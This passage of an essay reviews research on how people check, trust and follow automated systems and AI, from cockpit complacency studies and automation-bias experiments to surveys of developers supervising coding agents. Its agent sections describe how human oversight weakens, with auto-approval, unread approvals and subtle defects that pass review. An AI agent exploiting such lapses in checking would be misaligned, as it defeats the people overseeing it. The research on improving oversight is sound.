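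AI judgment has recently become good enough to make this a common situation. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 in spring 2026 and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. That doesn't prove they are equal, but any remaining difference is too small for this comparison to detect.

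The professionals kept some advantage as individuals. Wilson reports that four of the ten beat every individual bot, and that professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, so someone who consults a bot without knowing its record could get much worse advice than the near tie suggests. But most people deciding whether to trust a forecast would do worse on their own than these professionals, which makes deferring to a top bot more sensible for them.

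A second comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, tests AI models against superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The institute announced its result in July 2026 under the title *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) concluded that the best language models were close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but a year earlier he had written that the models couldn't compete.

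Forecasting contests are unusually favorable to delegation. Their questions have clear answers, and the bots' makers compete to be accurate. A shopping assistant that recommends a mattress may belong to a company that sells mattresses. Many decisions also depend on more than a forecast. A bot may estimate a person's chances of finding work near their aging parents better than the person can, but that doesn't settle whether the person should move. Riley expects people to state their goals and get more help reaching them, while remaining "the arbiters of what success looks like". Sherwin, by contrast, expects many people to hand over ethical decisions as well, partly to relieve their anxiety.

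Sensible delegation still involves some checking. Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer and Google vice president, recommends light scrutiny for a poem and much more for medical or financial advice. Smart proposes a "two-source rule" for important decisions, which means asking at least two competing AI systems as well as trusted people, and pausing if the systems disagree.

The value of Smart's rule depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose two systems each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and get ten wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 82 questions and be wrong on only one of those. If they share eight of their errors, they will agree on 96 questions and be wrong on eight of those, so the user learns almost nothing from their agreement. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so some shared errors seem likely.

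Tim Kelly, a technology policy specialist at the World Bank, thinks it is mostly good that AI will fade into the background, because people have other things to worry about. But he grants that growing dependence may make them oblivious to the risks and to their own loss of agency, which is a serious problem for the case for delegation. If the shop owner loses her skill at judging deliveries, as the pastor might with sermons, following the system will look more sensible every year, partly because she will have less to compare it with.

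The argument also covers only people who chose to delegate. When a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant hasn't chosen to delegate that decision. The software may serve the bank well on average and still be wrong about this applicant, who has no reason to accept the decision just because automating it made sense for the bank.

### Whether refusing costs people their say

David Vivancos, who runs a technology company in Madrid, believes resisting AI is a mistake because it can't succeed. He expects AI to influence most aspects of daily life within ten years, and probably within five. He calls resistance "an illusion of choice" and compares it to resisting the evolution of language. Even a hermit, he writes, will benefit from weather forecasts and emergency services that use AI. He expects early adopters to learn to live with AI and guide everyone else, while resisters fall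 further behind. He predicts that economic collapse, the loss of talented people and weak security will eventually force resisters to adopt AI in a hurry and on other people's terms. In his view, people who spend the intervening years debating whether to accept AI will lose their chance to influence how it is adopted.

Vivancos warns against passive acceptance. He says people who habitually let AI think for them lose particular skills and also the ability to learn, and he wants "mental gyms" where they can exercise their minds. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist at the Illinois Institute of Technology, takes a similar position. He tells people to stop fighting AI, find out what it can and can't do, and try again a year later, but he says they remain responsible for their own decisions.

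Fortnow observes that resisters usually attack AI's abilities, and he predicts that their arguments will disappear as the systems improve. The forecasting results partly support him. But some objections would remain even if the systems performed better. Calvin Alexander, the Louisiana prisoner who lost a parole hearing because of his risk score, objected to having no hearing, and a more accurate score would not have given him one.

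The hermit example also conflates using AI with obeying it. Someone can benefit from a weather forecast and still decide to go out in the rain. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, rejects the premise that everyone must adapt. In her view, it presents AI as inevitable, when people can still decide through politics how much to invest in it.

Refusing to use an AI system can also give people influence. A union has more bargaining power if its members refuse to use a system until their employer changes it than if they already use it every day. Vivancos has a point about knowledge, though, because people who have never used a system may not know which changes to ask for. People who have tried the system but can still do without it may be in the best position to negotiate.

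His argument works better against a lone resister than against an organized group. Schulzrinne agrees that a company can't give up AI on its own if doing so reduces its profits. But he thinks companies might welcome common rules against practices such as opaque decision-making, because the rules would bind their competitors too.

### Five questions that divide the views

These views differ from one another, and from the prediction of passive acceptance, on five questions about behavior. The first mainly concerns people who watch a machine, the next two concern people who take its advice, and the last two matter most for people subject to its decisions. The answers may differ across these situations, so a view that is right about drivers supervising a car could be wrong about borrowers whose loans a machine decides.

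| Question | Passive acceptance needs | Resistance needs | Adaptation needs | Sensible delegation needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people stop checking? | Yes, even when a missed error would be costly | At first, but less as they grow wary | Yes, until failures teach them to check again | Only as far as the error rate and the stakes justify |
| Do they follow advice they could have seen was wrong? | Often, and experience changes little | Less often as the novelty wears off | Less often with practice | Seldom; most of the errors they accept are ones they couldn't have spotted |
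| When do they reject algorithms? | Seldom, whatever the quality | Often, including some that perform well | After seeing them fail, and only until they improve | When their own judgment or another adviser's is better |
| Is passivity learned? | Either answer, if it lasts even when acting would work | If it is, people can unlearn it when resistance succeeds | If it is, experience of control can reverse it | Mostly not; people who look passive have usually chosen to delegate |
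| Does unease turn into refusal? | Rarely | Often enough to change what companies and governments do | Sometimes, until someone fixes the problem | Mainly when a system performs badly or serves someone else |

Brin's version of adaptation could still hold if the answers to the first two questions are discouraging, provided that competing systems catch the errors people miss. Rehn's argument holds only if people stop checking and don't start again while their work still looks good. Vivancos's argument depends most on the fifth question. It requires that refusal be rare, that it gain people little when it does happen, and that early adopters gain real influence over how companies and governments use AI.

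## Whether people stop checking machines that usually work

Much of what psychologists know about checking comes from factories and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that engineers often automate a process because they consider its operator unreliable, then leave the operator to do whatever they couldn't automate. Much of that work is watching for the automatic system to go wrong, then taking over or calling someone more experienced. Bainbridge ranked this among the worst kinds of job, "very boring but very responsible".

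Bainbridge also doubted that anyone could monitor an automated system well. Vigilance experiments, which test how long people can keep looking for something rare, had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working, and operators won't pay much attention to a system that has behaved acceptably for a long time. The classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but she objected that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

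Even an attentive operator can't check each decision as it happens, because a computer can decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company bought the system because human judgment wasn't good enough, that judgment is a weak safeguard against the system's mistakes. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

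The operators Lisanne Bainbridge described weren't passive by temperament. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Bronwyn Williams expects people who are given a choice to give it up, but these operators chose to do the work themselves. This was only one plant, and they were workers whose status depended on their skills.

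### How attention drifts away

People can become complacent without deciding to be careless. Suppose a pilot has an automatic system that monitors the engine gauges and reports any fault. At first the pilot checks the gauges too, and finds that the system has missed nothing. Steering and fuel need constant attention, and a pilot who neglects them soon sees the result. The pilot checks the gauges less often because checking them never reveals a fault the system missed. Then the system misses a fault while the pilot is busy with the fuel, and the pilot misses it too.

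Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, produced this effect in the laboratory. Across two experiments, 40 people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at either a high or a low level for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

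After about 20 minutes, participants using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those using a routine whose reliability kept changing. However, when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability was constant.

The main comparison was between machines that performed steadily and machines whose performance changed. Some of the steady machines were consistently poor, so people may stop checking a machine that is predictable even if it isn't excellent. People who only had to monitor the machine watched it well, which suggests that laziness doesn't fully explain the missed failures. Those who missed failures had probably put their effort into flying. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash while making dinner is in much the same position as these busy participants.

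Removing the other tasks may not help for long, though. The flight sessions lasted only 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could watch. In a driving simulator, people spent 40 minutes in a partly automated car, watching for hazards that represented possible failures of the automation. They became worse at detecting hazards as the drive went on, and did worse when the researchers made the watching more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress, which suggests that a person who stops checking may be worn out rather than contented.

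Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that people become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. This is a problem for the prediction that people will adapt through experience, because an expert has usually spent years with a machine that worked, and that teaches people to stop watching it. Practice that includes deliberate machine failures may work better.

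### When rare checking is the best policy

A missed failure doesn't prove that anyone was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, made this objection in 2000. In a passage that the aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes in *Complacency*, they wrote that to call behavior complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". A pilot can look at only one gauge at a time, so even the best schedule for checking them will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often the pilot should have looked and show that the pilot looked less often.

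How often someone should check a machine depends on how much loss a check can be expected to prevent. This is the probability of an error, multiplied by the chance that the check will catch it and by the loss if nobody does. A check is worth making if the expected loss it prevents outweighs the time, effort and money the check takes.

Suppose an office's software gets 1% of invoices wrong. A clerk who checks an invoice has an 80% chance of catching an error, and an uncaught error costs $200. A check is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × $200, or $1.60, on average. If the clerk's time costs $2 per check, the office loses an average of 40 cents per check. But if an uncaught error costs $1,000, a check is worth $8, and the clerk should check every invoice.

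| Error rate | Chance that a check catches the error | Loss if nobody catches it | Value of a check | Worth making at a cost of $2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | $200 | $1.60 | No |
| 1% | 80% | $1,000 | $8 | Yes |
| 5% | 80% | $200 | $8 | Yes |
| 1% | 10% | $1,000 | $1 | No |

In the bottom row, a clerk whose quick glance catches one error in ten has little reason to check, even when a mistake is expensive. Telling people to check more therefore does little good if they check badly.

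The rule also depends on the clerk knowing the error rate. Suppose the clerk sensibly stops checking the $200 invoices, and then an update raises the software's error rate from 1% to 5%. Each check is now worth $8, but nothing prompts the clerk to start again. If the office handles 100 invoices a week, a clerk who checked them all would find about four errors in the first week, and one who checked ten a week would find an error about every two and a half weeks. A clerk who checked none would learn of the errors when a supplier complained. An occasional check is therefore worth more than the rule implies, because it can also show that the software has changed.

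Checking takes attention from other work, and the harm to that work can outweigh the benefit of the check. Bainbridge mentions a study in which performance got worse with a computer's help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. In the 1993 experiment, participants likewise had to look away from their other tasks to check the monitored systems. The results from participants with changing automation showed that people could catch more failures, but not that this was worth the extra attention.

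Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to settle this by modeling the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. They then applied the model to data from earlier research. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently, as the complacency explanation predicts, but they became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made them less so. The best strategy in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the simple rule a check becomes less valuable as errors become rarer. Researchers can therefore judge the same behavior differently, depending on how they set the penalties in their models.

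### Whether "complacency" explains anything

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected to the concept of complacency in 2004, arguing that it labels behavior without explaining it. For example, an investigator might say that a pilot missed a dead gauge because of complacency, when the only evidence of complacency is that the pilot missed the gauge.

Dekker later widened the criticism in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), arguing that human-factors researchers tend to treat variation in how people work as a problem to eliminate or control, although few of their solutions would work without it. A pilot who looks away from a dependable gauge to deal with a storm is using the same flexibility that makes human pilots useful.

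The attentional account answers part of this objection because experiments could have refuted its predictions. If a shift of attention causes the misses, they should become more common when people have other tasks, and they should take some time to appear. Parasuraman and colleagues found both. Researchers can also record where people look, which gives them evidence of complacency apart from the miss itself. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection still holds for an investigator studying a single accident, who usually has nothing to compare it with.

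### Supervising AI agents

Because of AI agents, the job of watching a machine now extends well beyond factories and cockpits. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so most of the evidence is about programmers.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience do this in about 20% of sessions, a share that rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for users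 with around ten sessions.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users no longer approve each step but still watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. If they had stopped paying attention, interruptions should have become rarer.

That is plausible, but the two trends don't prove it. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one when asked, so they have little need to interrupt. With automatic approval, interrupting is the main way left to object, so interruptions could rise even if users objected to fewer actions. Many interruptions also aren't objections. Anthropic found that users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them, and in 17% stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. The technology news site The Decoder, in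 *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, concluded from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate is nearly double that of new users, but about 91% of their turns still run without interruption.

Some of the change may also come from who keeps using the product. Anthropic's comparison, published in February 2026, covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Many people who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it before reaching that many sessions. Anthropic also points out that the default setting pushes newcomers towards approving each action, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

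Anthropic didn't measure how many bad actions users let through, so it can't distinguish complacency from better supervision. The checking rule suggests that much of the relaxed supervision could be sensible, because a mistake that the user can undo usually does less harm. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. But people in this sample were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones, where involvement seems more important. Anthropic attributes this partly to the difficulty of approving every step as the number of steps grows.

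Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action an AI agent takes. Anthropic sells these agents, so the advice is in its interest, but Bainbridge's point about the log also supports the advice. People who have to approve everything may click without reading. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people approve 93% of agents' requests. That could be because hardly anyone reads the requests or because nearly all of them are fine.

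Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they supervise their agents. Fifty-seven percent said they watch the output and intervene when needed, which fits Anthropic's interpretation, but 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. That share was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because an agent can delete data or read a file of passwords without leaving any trace in the code it hands over.

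People who delegate sensibly should look more closely when a mistake would do more harm. The developers' answers fit this only in part. 21% often let an agent read secrets and other sensitive files without close review, while 36% often let one access the internet and connected tools without it. But the 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approvals without close review than the others did, for six of the seven types of action.

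Developers who knew about the dangers didn't report being more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. This counts against the expectation that people become warier as they learn about the risks. However, the developers were volunteers describing their own habits, and some may have relied on other protections, such as limits on what the agent could reach.

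Although 83% of them said agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. And 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Like the drivers in the simulator, some of these people may check less because checking is exhausting.

### Checking without finding the mistake

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes to find out how often people miss them, which a survey can't show. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to help. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a hidden defect in the other two. In a billing task, for example, the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

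Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a defect, they still rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

Hardly any of them had stopped checking, and in 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required tests. But in 23 cases the extra checks were too general to be much use, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognize it. Many of their checks were like the clerk's quick glance, except that they also left people feeling they had checked, and an employer who counted checks would have missed the problem.

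The experiment isn't a clean test of complacency, because the agent was wrong in four of the six tasks and so didn't usually work. Participants may have trusted it because they had used better agents elsewhere. One also said that the tasks felt too low-stakes to justify more effort, which is a good reason to check less under the checking rule.

A visible failure may keep people alert only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the true drop could be much smaller. Still, Parasuraman and Manzey's account would predict a drop, since a success gives people a reason to turn their attention elsewhere.

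Participants did better after learning about failures they hadn't noticed. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. More of them recognized the defect, though they didn't check more often. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement. These results give some support to the prediction that people will adapt, but only when someone who knows the right answer tells them what they missed.

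In a survey of 21 experienced programmers for *Hedwig* (2026), a proposal for supervising coding agents, 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern. They still didn't want constant interruptions. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice* that developers also supervise agents before any work begins, when they configure an agent and plan its task, and continue as they verify the results. If oversight were measured only by counting approvals, a developer who spends an hour restricting what an agent can access and then lets it run unattended would look complacent.

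Programmers can run the code to see whether it works, an advantage many other people lack. Anthropic expects checking to take more effort in fields such as law, medicine and finance, and in some fields as much expertise as doing the work. A layperson is therefore less likely to catch an error. So someone who has an agent draft a will might be right not to spend an evening checking it, however serious a mistake would be, and would do better to pay a lawyer to read it.

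## Whether people follow advice that is wrong

People who have stopped checking a machine can miss its mistakes because they never look. When a machine gives wrong advice, however, the person who follows it may have the evidence against it right in front of them. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick created that situation in a 1999 experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, which later work on automation bias still cites.

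*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the procedure. Eighty students flew eight short flights on a desktop simulator. They had to keep a moving target centered with a joystick, respond when any of four gauges went into the red, and press a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half did this unaided. The other half had a monitoring aid that displayed a message when something needed a response and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. A student who noticed a conflict between the aid and the gauges or map therefore had no reason to side with the aid.

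The aid failed to report six of the 100 events and gave wrong directions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 41% of the unreported events (omission errors), while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed an average of 65% of the wrong directions (commission errors), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Students with the aid did better overall than those without it, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, but lost about two on the events it missed and four on those where its directions were wrong. Later accounts sometimes get this wrong. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) gives rates of 55% for omission and nearly 100% for commission, and says that people with an aid performed worse than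 people without one.

So relying on the aid was better than having no aid. But the students could have avoided most of the losses by glancing at the gauge whenever a message appeared. They don't seem to have put the effort they saved into flying, because they tracked the target no better than the unaided students did.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it reported 81% of events when it reported 94%. A survey would have shown that they had healthy doubts about the aid, yet most of them followed at least four of its six wrong directions. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

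In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that people working in pairs made about as many errors as people working alone. Telling them they must verify every direction made no clear difference. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six under the usual instructions to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors.

### Pilots and radiologists

Professionals, not just students earning course credit, can follow wrong advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test of pilots on simulated flights. A cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and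 that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. This test may be the source of Qadir and Mumtaz's figure of nearly 100%.

The pilots' answers are a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how they would treat a machine's advice. Someone with seconds to decide may reasonably fear ignoring a fire more than an unnecessary shutdown, but the pilots gave a different view when they had time to think.

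*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a standard category. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

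| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestions were right and a lot when they were wrong, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. This gives some support to the prediction that people will adapt, although the helpful experience came from reading mammograms, which people may do less as they hand the work to AI. The table also has no column for radiologists working without any suggestion, so it doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from losing good advice and how much from the harm done by bad advice.

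A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues looked at clinical decision support, the software that offers doctors alerts and suggested diagnoses. It found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26%. This figure compares clinicians who received wrong advice with those who received none. Qadir and Mumtaz repeat it as the extra risk for people who follow wrong advice, but those people are wrong by definition. The increase is relative, so if 20 out of 100 unaided decisions would have been wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

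That effect is much smaller than the radiologists' results suggest. The software was also much simpler than a chatbot and couldn't write fluent explanations or answer follow-up questions. As recently as 2025, Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* described research on automation bias in modern AI workplaces as limited.

### ChatGPT and trick questions

The most detailed evidence on chatbots comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments using seven questions from a Cognitive Reflection Test. These questions bring a tempting wrong answer to mind before the right one. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

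In the first experiment, 359 people took the test in a university laboratory. 121 worked alone, and 238 had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, inside the questionnaire and could use it as much as they liked or ignore it. Shaw and Nave had given the chatbot hidden instructions, so for each question it gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

People opened the chat on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The 80% leaves out cases where people didn't open the chat. Across all the questions for which the chatbot had a wrong answer ready, people opened the chat and followed that answer about 42% of the time.

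People without the chatbot got 46% of the questions right. People with it got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% when its answer was wrong. Since it was wrong about half the time, they averaged about 51%, which was still better than people without it. If they had responded the same way to a chatbot that was right only 36% of the time, they would have scored the same as people without one.

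Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They accept that this can be sensible when the system is more accurate than the person. But a high follow rate doesn't show how carefully people thought, because someone who reads the chatbot's explanation closely and is convinced gives the same answer as someone who copies it unread. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones people tend to find convincing, and more than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong too.

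The results for confidence are more worrying, because someone who feels surer after following bad advice has no reason to look for a second opinion. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Chatbot users who happened to receive more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every question, people were equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

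In the second experiment, all 485 participants could use the chatbot, and some had only 30 seconds per question. More than a third used it once or never, and they did about as well as people who had no chatbot. Those who consulted it followed about three-quarters of its wrong answers, with or without the time limit. In both experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers in the first experiment, but not in the second.

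In the third experiment, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people who got neither. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92% against 88%, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. Yet they still followed 58% of its wrong answers, despite repeatedly seeing that it made mistakes. Because Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, the experiment doesn't show which had more effect. Outside a laboratory, people often have something to lose but seldom learn within seconds that they were wrong.

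In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations did not noticeably help people reject the AI system's wrong advice. People rejected 40% of it when it came without an explanation and 38% when it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Measuring over-reliance

An 80% follow rate for wrong advice includes people who would have made the same mistake without it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) exclude them by recording answers before and after the advice and leaving out every case where the advice matches the first answer. The remaining cases are of two kinds, each with its own measure, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas.

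| Measure | Top of the fraction | Bottom of the fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | Cases where the person switches to the right answer | Cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right |
| Relative self-reliance | Cases where the person keeps the right answer | Cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong |

A perfect user of advice would score 1 on both measures. The rate of over-reliance is 1 minus relative self-reliance, and the rate of under-reliance is 1 minus relative AI reliance.

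Suppose a birdwatcher sorts 100 photographs of two similar gulls, then sees an app's answer for each one and decides whether to change her own. She is right about 70 at first, and the app is right about 80. Both are right about 60 and both are wrong about ten, so only the app is right about 20 and only she is right about ten. She switches to the app's answer in 15 of those 20, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. She keeps her own answer in four of the ten that only she got right, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. In the other six, she over-relies on the app by switching to its wrong answer.

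If she never changes an answer the app agrees with, she finishes with 79 photographs right, nine more than she got alone and one fewer than if she had copied the app every time. She gained 15 right answers by switching to the app's answer when it was right, and lost only six by over-relying on it 60% of the time.

Without the participant's first answers, a researcher would see only that the app was wrong about 20 photographs and that the participant gave its answer for 16 of them, a follow rate of 80%. But the participant would have been wrong about ten of those 16 even without the app.

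Shaw and Nave didn't ask people for a first answer before they saw the chatbot's advice, so their results don't give the two measures directly. The scores of people working without the chatbot are a rough substitute. If people got 45.8% of answers right without it and 31.5% right when it was wrong, then wrong advice lowered their score by 14.3 points, or 31% of the answers they would have got right. The same method can also estimate the share of wrong answers that the chatbot corrected when it was right.

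| Group | Right with no chatbot | Right when the chatbot was right | Right when the chatbot was wrong | Share of wrong answers corrected | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 46% | 31% |
| Third experiment, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 45% | 28% |
| Third experiment, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 47% | 29% |

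Money and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers but, surprisingly, hardly changed the share of right answers they lost because of the chatbot (last two columns). The most likely explanation is that motivated people worked out more of the answers themselves and so had more reason to reject the chatbot's. It isn't clear that they also got better at keeping answers they would have reached alone.

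These estimates are rough. In the third experiment, each person answered only one question without the chatbot, so the share of right answers lost could easily be off by nine or ten points. The shares also include people who never opened the chat, so those who did must have lost more. Still, a loss of about three right answers in ten better shows how much the chatbot misled people than a follow rate of 80% does.

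Researchers haven't settled on one way to measure whether people follow wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis identify three main approaches to appropriate reliance and say that little research has tested whether these approaches work across different fields. That makes it risky to compare percentages from different experiments.

Schemmer and colleagues also distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern that a person could spot, from systematic ones, which people may learn to recognize. Judging each answer separately helps only if some of the errors are recognizable. Skitka's students could have recognized the errors they accepted by looking at a gauge. Many of Shaw and Nave's participants could have recognized theirs too, since nearly half of the answers from people working alone were right. These findings count against the expectation, held by people who defend delegation, that most of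 the errors users accept are unrecognizable.

### Doctors with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional references. Half of them saw GPT-4o's original recommendations, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

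Reviewers scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

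The averages understate the harm the errors did, because half of the second group's cases contained no errors. If the six cases were equally hard and the groups did equally well on the unaltered ones, physicians with flawed advice must have been right in about 62% of the flawed cases. That drop from 90% would be alarming in a hospital. But it also means that these physicians reached the right diagnosis in most of the flawed cases, partly because some of them never asked for the advice.

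The trial shows that flawed advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because all the physicians had it, or whether flawed advice was worse than no advice, because they all had access to ChatGPT.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, some of the same researchers (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a later model, and again planted errors in the recommendations for three. Some of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a colored traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The traffic light may have prompted them to use knowledge they already had, which would mean the others missed errors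 they could have spotted. Or they may have deferred to the light much as the others deferred to ChatGPT.

### From planted errors to ordinary ones

In all these experiments, the machine was wrong far more often than a good current system would be on similar tasks. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events out of 100, the adviser on car prices was wrong one time in four, and the chatbot and the recommendations given to physicians were wrong about half the time. Researchers plant errors because they need enough of them to study, and waiting for natural ones is becoming less practical. For *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), Peh, Dodgson and colleagues wanted test questions that a person couldn't pass by handing in an AI system's answer. In about 700 simulated runs, a current model on its own could overcome many of the familiar ways of making a task hard.

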